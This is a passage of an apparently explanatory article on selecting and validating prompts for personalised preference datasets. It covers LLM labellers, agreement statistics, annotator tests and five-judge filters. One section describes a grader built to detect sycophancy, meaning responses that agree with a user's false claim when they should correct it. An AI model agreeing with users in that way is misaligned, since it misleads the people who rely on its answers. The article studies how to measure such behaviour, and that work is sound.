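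Zhao and colleagues write that repeatedly changing the prompt and its examples made the difficulty ratings reliable, but they give no accuracy figure. They report human checks only for a different model, which judged whether chatbots' answers respected the preferences. They found errors in 5% of a sample of 200 of its judgments.

*PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts PrefEval's method, with questions written around the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The dataset has 1,200 preferences, 120 for people high in each trait and 120 for people low in it. Each preference comes with a question and four possible answers, only one of which suits the person. At least one unsuitable answer has to look reasonable to someone who does not know the preference.

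GPT-4o-mini checked that one answer fitted the preference and the other three did not. Its verdicts agreed closely with the human annotators' consensus (kappa 0.917). But this task is simpler than applying the reasonable-disagreement test, because the preference is written down and the labeller only has to match an answer to it.

PACIFIC also had a language model choose answers without seeing the user's preference. The model picked the intended answer 25.75% of the time, about the rate of random guessing among four options, compared with 46.25% on 200 PrefEval questions. A model that can often find the intended answer without knowing anything about the user may be picking the answer most people would like, so PACIFIC's questions seem to depend more on the user than PrefEval's do.

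The score does not support the researchers' further conclusion that all four answers are equally attractive to someone who does not know the preference. A model that always chose the most cautious answer would also score 25% if that answer were the intended one in a quarter of the questions, even though such a model strongly favors one answer over the others.

### Varying the responses

Some dataset builders put less effort into choosing prompts and more into collecting several good responses. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) wanted open-ended prompts for *PersonalLLM* but describe no test for finding them. They pooled 37,919 prompts from four existing collections, removed those longer than 2,400 characters and drew 10,402 of the rest at random. A random draw leaves the share of factual questions about the same. They then generated eight responses to each prompt with strong models, including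 GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to avoid pairs in which one response is obviously worse.

PersonalLLM simulated users by giving different weights to ten existing reward models. The simulated users' choices varied more on prompts with words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on prompts beginning with "who", "when" or "where". A keyword search might therefore be an easy first step in sorting prompts, but this result does not show how well it would work with real users. It would also misclassify prompts such as "Who was the greatest footballer?", which begins with "who" but has no agreed answer.

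Zollo and colleagues consider the mixture of prompts useful because a chatbot has to learn when to personalise as well as how. A benchmark with only personalisable prompts would not show whether a chatbot adapts every answer to the user, like the one that brought up crime statistics while explaining gross domestic product. Builders who filter a dataset for training may therefore want to keep some of the rejected prompts for testing.

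In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang and colleagues extended the idea of varied responses and tested it on people. They generated model responses to 60 everyday prompts, including requests for travel recommendations and writing help, and curated three for each prompt by hand. One response was balanced, and the other two took opposite sides on some value, such as tradition against secular reason. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, showing each person 20 of the prompts, and choices varied widely within every country. Ordinary prompts can therefore divide people if the responses reflect different values.

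The researchers also ran an experiment that shows the limits of selecting prompts. They took PRISM's prompts and had a GPT-4o judge choose whichever response was closer to a particular value. They then trained language models on these choices and measured how often the trained models' responses fitted the value better than the original models' did. The trained models won little more than half the time when the judge had chosen between PRISM's own responses, but about 70 to 90% of the time when it had chosen between responses that a model had written to represent diverse values. The prompts were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the responses.

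This experiment concerns broad values, so it does not show that PRISM's responses are too similar to reveal whether someone likes short answers or lists. The same judge also chose the training responses and scored the results. Still, a builder who wants to learn people's values cannot rely on disputed prompts alone.

### Looking for disagreement during collection

Community Alignment, a dataset by Zhang and colleagues, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries. Annotators wrote some of the opening prompts so that the dataset would reflect what people really ask chatbots. The researchers supplied the rest so that many annotators would judge the same prompts. Each opening prompt came with three responses meant to represent diverse values and one ordinary response from Meta's Llama model.

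At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a builder can measure disagreement instead of having a labeller guess it. If users split 70/30 between two responses, ten annotators would all agree only 3% of the time, compared with about 25% for four. The annotators also completed a median of 26 conversations each, compared with six in PRISM, which gives more evidence about each person's tastes.

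PRISM has one judge per prompt. It relies on the instructions for its three types of conversation to get people to raise disputed subjects. Kirk and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic to check whether the instructions had worked.

| Type of conversation | Topics that became more common |
|---|---|
| Anything | Popular culture, recipes and cooking, travel |
| Something important to the participant | Relationships, job searches, religion and spirituality |
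| Something people disagree about | Abortion, gender and LGBTQ+ identity, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict |

The instructions clearly changed what people wrote about, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the type of conversation is an imperfect guide to how subjective a prompt is. Someone who picks a controversial subject may ask a factual question about it, such as how many countries allow abortion. A recipe request in an "anything" conversation may reveal more about the person. Keeping only the controversial conversations would therefore be a poor substitute for labelling the prompts.

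Only 32% of the PRISM pairs that entered Ryan and colleagues' labelling stage reached PersonalRewardBench, even though PRISM's designers had sought disagreement. Some pairs were lost because whole users were removed. The responses probably contributed too, because participants could choose the subject but not the responses themselves. After the opening prompt, both responses came from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues found that such responses were more alike in style and content than responses from different models.

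### Comparing the methods

| Dataset | Question behind the selection | Unit | Who or what applies it | Share kept | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalRewardBench, Ryan and colleagues | Could reasonable users disagree? | Prompt and responses | GPT-4o-mini with 15 demonstrations | 39% of Arena pairs, 51% of PRISM pairs | Hand-labelled Arena examples |
| PERSONA, Castricato and colleagues | Is the question controversial? | Opening prompt | Two text rules, then GPT-4 zero-shot | 48% | Of the role-play, not the selection |
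| PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues | Is the prompt short enough? | Prompt | A length limit, then a random draw | 27% | None of the selection |
| PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues | Would a general answer violate the preference? | Preference and question | People and language models | About 10% | People did part of the selection |
| PACIFIC, Zhao and colleagues | Does only one answer fit the preference? | Preference, question and four answers | GPT-4o-mini | 1,200 pairs (no share given) | Kappa of 0.917 with human consensus |
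| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | Do people around you disagree about this? | Conversation | Participants, in about a third of conversations | No filter | Topics changed with the instructions |
| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | Do the responses represent diverse values? | Set of responses | The model that writes them | No filter | Ten or more people judged each of 2,582 prompts |

These shares can't be used to rank the methods by strictness, because they measure different things. PersonalLLM's 27% mainly reflects the size of a random sample, PERSONA's 48% is a share of opening prompts, and Ryan and colleagues' figures are shares of pairs that also seem to reflect the loss of whole users.

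Builders collecting new data have the best options, because they can collect varied responses and repeated judgments, which make disagreement visible. For old conversations with one judge each, the reasonable-disagreement test is the only question in the table that covers taste, values and presentation without requiring a stated preference. Only Ryan and colleagues report how often a labeller's verdicts on such a question match human ones. But all their hand-labelled examples came from Chatbot Arena, while 93% of the pairs in the final collection come from PRISM.

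## Checking the labeller against human judgments

Ryan and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own on Chatbot Arena examples. The labels matched 77% of the time when the model was given no demonstrations and 83% of the time when it was given some. A labeller that is right 83% of the time can still produce a dataset in which a third of the prompts are unsuitable. How far a builder can trust the labeller also depends on how many examples were compared and whether the human labels are right.

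### The 77% and 83% figures

Neither figure can come from a single run on the 50 test examples, where every possible score is an even percentage. Both are possible scores on the 30 development examples and on the full set of 100. They could also be averages over several runs on the test examples. Ryan and colleagues do not say which examples they used, so this is only an inference from the arithmetic.

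Under either of the simpler explanations, 83% would be too high. A search for good demonstrations keeps whichever set scores best on the development examples, so the winning score is partly luck. The full set of 100 questions also includes the 20 training examples, and the 15 demonstrations in the final prompt may come from those. In that case, the prompt contained the answers to 15 of the 100 questions. If the model got all 15 right, it was right on 68 of the other 85, or 80%.

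The number of examples also limits how precise the figures can be. A 95% confidence interval is a range of long-run accuracies that are reasonably compatible with a result. For a proportion p measured on n examples, Wilson's formula for the interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Correct verdicts | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 23 of 30 | 77% | 59–88% |
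| 25 of 30 | 83% | 66–93% |
| 77 of 100 | 77% | 68–84% |
| 83 of 100 | 83% | 74–89% |

The model judged the same examples with and without demonstrations, so the test of whether the demonstrations helped is how many verdicts they corrected and how many they spoiled. The overlap between the two intervals does not settle the question. On 30 examples, the net gain was two correct verdicts. If the demonstrations changed only two verdicts, and each change was as likely to hurt as to help, both would help one time in four. On 100 examples, the net gain was six. If the demonstrations corrected ten verdicts and spoiled four, a net gain at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

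Fifty test examples would also have been too few to show whether demonstrations help. If demonstrations correct 10% of the labeller's verdicts and make another 4% wrong, accuracy rises by six points. The margin of error on that gain is about ten points either way with 50 examples, and about three points with 600.

Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the examples were personalisable. If 77 of the 100 were not, a program that labelled every prompt as not personalisable would score 77%. Ryan and colleagues do not report how many examples were personalisable, how many people labelled each one, or how often those people agreed.

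### Precision, recall and kappa

A labeller can mistakenly keep a prompt that is not personalisable or reject one that is. Suppose 300 of 1,000 prompts are truly personalisable and the labeller labels 83% of the prompts in each class correctly.

| | Personalisable | Not personalisable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller keeps | 249 | 119 | 368 |
| Labeller rejects | 51 | 581 | 632 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

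Researchers summarise such a table, called a confusion table, with several measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (249 + 581) / 1,000, or 83%.
- Precision is the share of kept prompts that are personalisable: 249 / 368, or 68%.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of personalisable prompts that the labeller keeps: 249 / 300, or 83%.
- Specificity is the share of unsuitable prompts that the labeller rejects: 581 / 700, or 83%.

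The labeller keeps 37% of the prompts, and almost a third of those are unsuitable. Its precision is lower than its accuracy because unsuitable prompts are more than twice as common as suitable ones, so a 17% error rate on them produces many false acceptances.

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between the labeller and the human labels with what chance would produce. The labeller keeps 36.8% of prompts and 30% are personalisable. If its verdicts were random, both would say "yes" for 0.368 × 0.30, or 11%, and both would say "no" for 0.632 × 0.70, or 44%. Chance agreement is therefore about 55%, and

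kappa = (0.83 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.62.

Labellers with the same accuracy can be very different in practice. The next table compares three that are each right about 830 of the 1,000 prompts.

| Labeller | Prompts kept | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: never keeps an unsuitable prompt | 130 | 100% | 43% | 0.52 |
| Balanced: errs equally often in each class | 368 | 68% | 83% | 0.62 |
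| Lenient: never rejects a personalisable prompt | 470 | 64% | 100% | 0.65 |

The cautious labeller has the lowest kappa but might suit a builder with plenty of conversations per user, because every pair it keeps is worth learning from. It would suit Chatbot Arena badly, because a visitor with ten personalisable prompts would have only about four left, below PersonalRewardBench's five-pair minimum. The lenient labeller would keep all ten, along with several prompts that reveal nothing about the visitor's preferences. That is more acceptable for a builder who can remove some bad pairs later, as Ryan and colleagues do with their five LLM judges. A single accuracy figure is not enough to tell whether GPT-4o-mini is cautious or lenient.

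### Estimating the true share of personalisable prompts

Because of these mistakes, the share of prompts that a labeller keeps is not the share that are personalisable. Let s be the true share. The labeller keeps a fraction of the personalisable prompts equal to its recall, and wrongly keeps a fraction of the others equal to 1 − specificity. The observed share is therefore

observed = recall × s + (1 − specificity) × (1 − s).

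Solving for s gives

s = (observed + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

In the example above, (0.368 + 0.83 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.83 − 1) gives back the true share of 30%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the diagnostic test is imperfect.

The observed share of personalisable prompts can be far above the true share when such prompts are rare. A labeller with 83% specificity would keep 17% of a collection of sums and translations in which no prompt was personalisable.

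The labelling stage kept 39% of the Arena pairs that entered it. If that were the model's acceptance rate, and if recall and specificity were both 83%, the true share of personalisable prompts would be 33%. It would be 16% if both were 66%, the bottom of the interval for 30 examples, and 37% if both were 93%. The stage also removed whole users, which adds uncertainty, so the published figures leave the share of personalisable prompts in Chatbot Arena largely unknown.

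The builder can use a different correction if people label a random sample of the same collection. The builder takes the share that the labeller keeps in the whole collection, then adds the average difference between the human labels and the labeller's verdicts in the sample. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the general method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023.

Suppose the labeller keeps 39% of 10,000 prompts. In a random sample of 400, it keeps 37%, while people mark 31% as personalisable. The labeller overestimates the share by six points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 prompts is 39 − 6, or 33%. This method doesn't need separate estimates of recall and specificity, and it doesn't assume that figures from one collection apply to another.

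The method saves little work, though, if the labeller disagrees with people on 17% of prompts. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 4.1 points, compared with 4.5 points from the 400 human labels alone. A labeller that disagreed on only 5% of prompts would reduce the margin to about 2.4 points.

Both corrections improve the estimate of the share, but they do not improve the dataset, because they do not identify which of the kept prompts are unsuitable.

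### From Chatbot Arena to PRISM

Ryan and colleagues labelled only Chatbot Arena examples by hand, but most of the pairs they selected come from PRISM. The same labeller with the same instructions can have different recall and specificity on different collections, because some prompts are harder to classify than others.

Suppose the labeller correctly rejects 95% of sums, translations and trick questions, but only 60% of factual questions on disputed subjects, such as how many countries allow abortion. If the first group makes up 80% of the unsuitable prompts in Chatbot Arena and the second makes up 20%, the labeller's specificity there is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%, or 88%. If the proportions are reversed in PRISM, its specificity there is 67%. These numbers are invented, but lower specificity on PRISM is plausible, since PRISM's designers asked participants to raise values and disputed subjects.

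Lower specificity does not necessarily mean lower precision. Suppose recall is 83% and 30% of prompts are personalisable in both collections. Precision would then be 75% in Chatbot Arena and 52% in PRISM. But if 60% of PRISM's prompts are personalisable, precision there would be 79%, because there would be fewer unsuitable prompts to mislabel. A check on Arena examples therefore cannot show whether the PRISM selection is better or worse.

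The conversations also differ in form, since about 92% of the PRISM data in PersonalRewardBench is multi-turn, compared with 15% of the Arena data. A labeller that reads "Can you say more about the second one?" has to work out from the earlier messages whether "the second one" is a chemical formula or a theory of justice. Demonstrations that are mostly single questions would help it little with this.

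### Which human judgments to use

All of these measures treat the human label as correct, but it can be wrong. A person who labels a prompt as personalisable is predicting what other reasonable people would want. Someone who has never cared about recipes, for example, may not realise how much cooks disagree about refried beans.

Errors in the human labels can make a labeller look worse than it is. If a human rater is right 90% of the time and the labeller 91%, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.90 × 0.91 + 0.10 × 0.09, or 83%, of the time. So a labeller with 83% agreement could be slightly more accurate than the person checking it. But if the rater and the labeller tend to make the same mistakes, agreement makes both look more accurate than they are. For example, a rater and a language model might both label only political questions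 as divisive.

A builder can choose among three standards.

| Standard | What a match with it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One author's label | The labeller applies the criteria as their author intended | The author's slips and blind spots count as correct |
| The majority of a panel | The labeller predicts disagreement about as a typical reader would | Shared blind spots remain, and a two-to-one vote looks like a unanimous one |
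| Observed disagreement among many annotators | The labeller identifies prompts on which people really choose differently | Mistakes and unreasonable views count as disagreement, and the result depends on the responses and on who takes part |

Labels from one author are the cheapest to collect, and they are enough to check whether a model applies the instructions as intended. They are weak evidence that the instructions select the right prompts, because the criteria and the labels both reflect that author's idea of reasonable disagreement.

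A panel reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If three people are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. The gain is smaller if all three are graduate students in the same department who find the same things controversial.

Observed disagreement is the only standard that does not rely on anyone's guess about other people. Community Alignment provides the necessary data, with at least ten judges for each of 2,582 prompts. But even ten judges leave many prompts in doubt. Suppose a builder counts a pair of responses as disputed if at least three of ten people choose the less popular one. This rule would count only about 62% of pairs with a true 70/30 split as disputed, along with 7% of pairs with a true 90/10 split. Lowering the threshold to two people would raise these shares to 85% and 26%.

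This standard can also penalise a labeller for being right. If three of ten annotators prefer a response that blames vaccines for autism, the prompt counts as disputed, and a labeller that rejects the prompt because the evidence is decisive appears wrong. Conversely, annotators may agree on a prompt that belongs in the dataset only because one of the responses is poor. Observed disagreement is therefore best used to check a panel's judgment, not to replace it.

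Sometimes a rater can see a good case for either label. Asked whether reasonable users would disagree on "Recommend a password manager", a rater could say "yes" because people reasonably want different features, or "no" because security experts would mostly recommend the same few products. Researchers call this rating indeterminacy. If the form accepts only "yes" or "no", the rater has to pick one, and the dataset records the choice as if the other label were wrong.

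Suppose that either answer is defensible for 20 of 100 test prompts, and that raters who must choose mark 14 of them "yes" and six "no". Two labellers both mark the 80 clear prompts correctly. One marks all 20 unclear prompts "yes" and scores 94%, while the other marks them all "no" and scores 86%. The eight-point gap makes the first labeller look much better, though both gave defensible answers. Offering raters a third option, "either is defensible", removes the problem. The builder can then measure accuracy on the clear prompts and separately decide how lenient the labeller should be on the rest.

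### The alternative annotator test

People disagree about the labels too, so a builder needs to know what score a competent person would get. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to test whether a language model matches a group of human raters about as well as one of the raters matches the others. The test requires at least three raters and, by the paper's estimate, 50 to 100 examples.

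The procedure leaves out one rater at a time. Suppose Ada, Bo and Cy have labelled 100 prompts and the builder leaves out Ada.

1. For each prompt, the builder works out what share of the remaining raters, Bo and Cy, gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as Ada.
2. The model gets a point if its share is at least as high as Ada's. Ada gets a point if her share is at least as high as the model's. A tie gives a point to both.
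3. The builder compares the two totals, with an allowance in the model's favour because its labels are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts.
4. A statistical test shows whether the model is reliably better than Ada's score minus the allowance. If it is, the model wins against Ada.

The builder repeats these steps for Bo and Cy, correcting for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

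Suppose that the model does better than Ada on six prompts, Ada does better on ten, and they tie on 84. Ada then leads by 94 points to 90. The model wins the t-test with an allowance of 15 points (p-value about 0.004) but not with an allowance of 10 (about 0.07). With only 50 prompts in the same proportions, the model would not win even with the 15-point allowance, because the p-value against each rater would be 0.029, just above the 0.027 that the correction for three tests requires.

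Ties are very common in this task. If Bo and Cy disagree about a prompt, either label matches exactly one of them, so Ada and the model always tie. With three raters and yes-or-no labels, the test therefore depends entirely on prompts where the other two raters agree. A builder needs more raters to learn how the labeller handles difficult prompts.

Calderon and colleagues tried the procedure on ten datasets with six language models. GPT-4o-mini, the model that Ryan and colleagues used, passed on six of the ten without demonstrations. No model passed on MT-Bench, in which experts say which of two chatbot conversations is better, although that dataset had only 120 examples. Results also varied within a dataset. On pictures of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. A pass on one labelling task is therefore poor evidence about another,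 so the reasonable-disagreement test needs its own check.

In the same experiments, four demonstrations made GPT-4o-mini much better at rating summaries from 1 to 5. Calderon and colleagues think the demonstrations helped the models use the scale as the human raters did. On the demonstration experiment's three tasks with fixed categories, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by only one to three points. GPT-4o's accuracy at judging emotional support for queer teenagers fell from 65% to 55% with demonstrations. The six-point gain that Ryan and colleagues report is thus possible, but it is larger than GPT-4o-mini's gains on those three tasks, which is another reason to measure it on more examples.

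Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when the task is to assign categories, a model that always predicts the majority label gets the best possible score. This scoring is appropriate for the labeller if the builder accepts the panel's majority as correct, but the test cannot detect a mistake that the whole panel makes. The test is also hard to pass when raters often contradict each other, which Calderon and colleagues consider useful because it can reveal unclear guidelines. Frequent contradictions over whether prompts are personalisable would suggest that the criteria need a definition of "reasonable".

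### When different people label different prompts

The alternative annotator test requires the same raters to label every example, which is difficult with volunteers or crowd workers who each label a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their method needs at least three labels per prompt but no record of who gave them.

A program draws prompts at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original set. For each prompt, it picks three human labels, then makes a copy in which the model's label replaces one of them. It measures agreement in both versions with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters. It repeats this several hundred times. The model passes if, in at least about 95% of the repetitions, replacing the human labels lowers agreement by less than a permitted amount.

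The permitted loss is 10% of the disagreement among people. If human agreement is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so agreement may fall by 0.06, to 0.34, when the model is included. Omar and colleagues chose the 10% figure using simulations in which they knew the correct labels. They found that about 100 examples are often enough, but that tasks with only two possible labels require more, as with a labeller that answers "personalisable" or "not personalisable".

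One real dataset, a collection of small photographs, also had known answers. Nine combinations of a model and a prompting method were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The permitted loss grows as people disagree more, so a useless model can pass when human labels are nearly random. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement is lower than that in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, including several for images, video and speech.

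Annotators often disagree on MultiPref's text pairs, and human agreement was 0.28. Replacing one person's preference with the choice of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33, while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. These models were predicting which response people prefer. A builder needs the labeller to recognise pairs on which people have no shared preference, and a model can be bad at that even if it predicts majority preferences well.

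The test result also depends on who is on the panel. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. If most raters come from a country where gun control causes little debate, a labeller that rejects prompts about gun control may pass easily. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group, which requires at least three labels per prompt from every group.

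Another variant rejects a model that makes the labels either too consistent or too inconsistent. It would suit a builder who uses language models as extra annotators to measure how divided people are, because a model that always gave the majority's label would make people seem less divided than they are.

### A grader with a separate test set

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed example of validation. Its grader, like Ryan and colleagues' labeller, is a language model given demonstrations, but it checks for sycophancy. It first assesses the user's claim, including whether the claim is true, false or contested, and then decides whether the response agreed when it should have corrected or qualified the claim.

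The researchers collected 126 examples by hand, used 27 as demonstrations and kept the other 99 for testing. Five people with experience of AI behaviour policies labelled the test examples, then reviewed their disagreements and settled on one label for each. The grader matched 92 of the 99 labels, or 92.9%, with a 95% interval of 86 to 97%. None of the 99 appeared in the prompt, so this figure avoids the ambiguity of Ryan and colleagues' 83%.

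For a larger check, three of the researchers independently labelled 299 more examples, then discussed the ones they disagreed on and could change their labels. The grader matched the final majority label on 275 examples (92%), with a kappa of 0.84.

| | Majority: inappropriate agreement | Majority: no inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Grader flags the response | 131 | 24 |
| Grader does not flag it | 0 | 144 |

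All 24 errors were false alarms, so recall was 100%, with specificity of 86% and precision of 85%. That precision depends on the high share of responses in this sample that agreed inappropriately, 44%. If the share were 10%, only about 44% of flags would be correct at the same recall and specificity. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such errors partly cancel when they compare the same grader's results under two conditions. A dataset filter makes no such comparison, so every false alarm or wrong acceptance affects what the builder keeps.

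After the raters discussed their labels, pairs of them agreed 91 to 97% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that these figures do not measure independent agreement, since a rater may have given way to a colleague's argument or confidence. If they had also published the labels from before the discussion, readers could see how difficult the task is for one person working alone.

The grader did worse where the raters remained divided. It matched the majority on 93% of the 269 examples on which all three raters gave the same yes-or-no label, but on only 79% of the 28 with a two-to-one split. The second figure is imprecise, with an interval of 60 to 90%. A similar pattern would matter for the reasonable-disagreement test, because a test set of clear cases, such as sums and poems, would overstate accuracy on the unclear prompts, where a builder most needs help.

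Accuracy of 92 or 93% doesn't show that this grader is better designed than Ryan and colleagues' labeller, because the tasks and examples are different. The 99 test examples came from the same hand-picked collection as the demonstrations, so they may be more alike than examples from ordinary conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report no score without demonstrations, so the benefit of the 27 demonstrations is unknown.

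Their grader's "contested" label is close to the reasonable-disagreement test. It applies to claims that have evidence on both sides and on which experts or reasonable people disagree, such as the claim that remote work is more productive. But the reported accuracy is for the final verdict on the response, so a builder who wanted to use the "contested" label to find disputed prompts would have to validate it separately.

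### A worked validation design

Suppose a builder wants to use GPT-4o-mini to select pairs from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and to know its precision and recall in each to within about five percentage points. The labeller has to approve both the prompt and the responses, so each example is a conversation with its two responses.

The builder first writes the criteria and chooses demonstrations using a development set of perhaps 100 examples from each collection. Once the instructions are final, the builder runs the labeller on the remaining examples. The builder then draws a random sample of 325 kept examples and another of 325 rejected examples from each collection.

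The size follows from the usual formula for the margin of error. To estimate a proportion p to within m, a builder needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

With an expected precision of 70% and a margin of five points, n is 323. Estimating recall also requires the rejected examples, because they contain the personalisable prompts that the labeller missed. Suppose the labeller kept 37% of a collection, and people judge 68% of the kept sample and 8% of the rejected sample to be personalisable. The labeller then kept personalisable examples equal to 0.37 × 0.68, or 25%, of the collection and missed 0.63 × 0.08, or 5%. Recall is therefore 25 / 30, or 83%, with a margin of about five points. Accepting margins of about ten points reduces the number of examples needed to a quarter.

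Three people who did not help write the criteria label all 1,300 examples without seeing the labeller's verdicts. They choose between "yes", "no" and "either is defensible", and give separate answers for the prompt and the responses. At a minute per example, this takes about 65 hours in total. The builder saves the independent labels and calculates kappa from them before any discussion, then uses the majority answer as the standard. If kappa is below about 0.2, the criteria are too vague to test a labeller against, and the builder should rewrite them first.

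The builder can use the same labels for the alternative annotator test. Since the design includes more kept examples than a random draw would, the builder first drops some at random to restore the collection's proportions. The labeller may fail because there are too few examples, so a failure does not prove that another person would label better. The builder should check how far the labeller's score falls short and, if the result is unclear, collect more labels. If the labeller passes but precision is only 68%, the builder can have people review the kept examples, or run the labeller with stricter instructions and accept lower recall.

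The builder can also test whether the panel's idea of disagreement is realistic by running the labeller on the prompts in Community Alignment that at least ten people judged. For each prompt, the builder calculates how often two randomly chosen annotators picked different responses, then compares the average for prompts the labeller accepts with the average for those it rejects. If the averages are, for example, 45% for accepted prompts and 25% for rejected ones, the labeller is finding real differences. If they are nearly the same, the labeller is not finding real differences in this dataset, even if it agrees closely with the panel.

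Once the builder has used the test examples to improve the instructions, those examples are no longer a fair test of the labeller. Testing the revised version requires a new random sample from each collection.

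## Finding disputed prompts from the behaviour of models

Besides asking a labeller to guess whether people would disagree about a prompt, researchers can look for signs of disagreement in how models handle the prompt and its responses. LLM judges may split over which response is better, or a reward model may predict that people's scores for a response will vary widely. A model may also be able to describe a believable person who would prefer the response that the actual user rejected. These signals are easy to collect for thousands of response pairs, but they can miss real disagreements and flag prompts on which people agree.

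### The five-judge filter

Ryan and colleagues designed the last filter of PersonalRewardBench to catch two kinds of bad pair. In the first, one response answers the question and the other is nonsense, so the choice is obvious. In the second, the user chose a nonsense response, by accident or to cause trouble.

They gave every pair to five LLM judges: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5 72B. Each judge compared the responses twice, in opposite orders, because LLM judges can favour whichever response comes first. The researchers then compared the ten verdicts with the user's choice. If all ten matched it, the pair was too obvious to keep, and if all ten contradicted it, the user had probably made a mistake.

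The paper's main text and appendix describe the filter slightly differently. The main text says that it keeps pairs with "high disagreement" among the judges, which suggests a close vote. The appendix says that it drops pairs on which all five judges agree, so a pair with a four-to-one vote would survive. The appendix also calls the dropped pairs "100% accurate", which taken literally means that every judge matched the user's choice. But it says they were dropped for being "too obvious or adversarial", and the judges would contradict an adversarial choice. The most natural reading is that the filter drops any pair with a unanimous verdict, whichever response the user chose.

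Suppose that 70% of users prefer response A, 30% prefer B, and all five judges prefer A. If the filter drops only the user choices that match the judges' preference, it deletes every choice of A and keeps every choice of B, so B looks like the universal favourite. If it also drops the choices that contradict the judges' preference, the disputed pair disappears from the data.

Dropping contradictions also removes evidence about unusual users. Someone who prefers one-line answers may repeatedly contradict all five judges. The filter treats each of these choices as a mistake, although together they show a stable preference that a personalised reward model could learn.

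### Why the judges agreed about films

The filter removed the request for films like the video game Factorio, although the answer is a matter of taste. The judges may have agreed because one of the responses was bad, or because they share a bias. Suppose one response named three films and the other named ten, with a sentence about each. Judges that all favour detail would choose the longer list, while a person who wanted a quick suggestion might choose the shorter one. Ryan and colleagues list only the prompt, so either explanation is possible.

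Shared biases can make the filter remove most of the pairs it should keep, because it drops pairs on which the judges are unanimous. If five judges voted like five random people from a population split 70/30, they would be unanimous on 17% of such pairs. If each judge instead picked the majority's favourite 95% of the time, they would be unanimous on 77%. The panel is also less varied than its size suggests, because two of the judges are versions of Llama, and GPT-4o-mini had already chosen which pairs reached the panel.

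Judges can also disagree when people's tastes don't differ. If two responses are nearly identical and each of the five judges picks one at random, they will disagree 94% of the time. Judges may also disagree over two answers to a hard programming question because they cannot tell which program works. The filter keeps both kinds of pair, so the earlier labelling stage has to remove them.

### Whether judges disagree where people do

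Dsouza and Kovatchev compared disagreement among models with disagreement among people on the 720 pairs that their students had judged. They first measured how predictable each response was to each model, without asking for a verdict, and treated the more predictable response as the model's choice. They counted small differences in predictability as no preference.

The models agreed with each other far more than people did. Weighted kappa was above 0.8 for most pairs of models, compared with 0.43 between people on a similar five-step scale. More importantly, the models disagreed about different examples than people did. The correlation between the size of model disagreement and human disagreement was about 0.1. The overlap between the examples that strongly divided models and those that strongly divided people was below 0.07, where 1 means identical sets.

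These results probably understate the connection, because disagreement between two people is a noisy measure. Even human disagreement in one annotation format had a correlation of only 0.2 with human disagreement in the other. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger judges in the five-judge filter. Dsouza and Kovatchev also asked four of the models how difficult each judgment was, and found no correlation between the answers and human disagreement.

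In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge declares a tie when people disagree. They used the judging instructions from Arena-Hard, a benchmark based on Chatbot Arena, and counted how often the judge named a winner.

| Human verdicts on the pair | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the better response | 73.1% | 64.6% |
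| Most people call it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strong preferences in both directions | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner less often when people saw little difference between the responses, but it named one about as often when people strongly disagreed as when they agreed. A dataset builder who used ties to find disputed pairs would therefore mostly find pairs in which people see little difference.

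The judge also had consistent preferences on pairs that had divided people. When one response complied with a request and the other refused, it preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Among refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of their comparisons and lost 12%, while those that clearly stated an inability to comply won only 22%. If all five judges had such preferences, they would often be unanimous about pairs that divide people.

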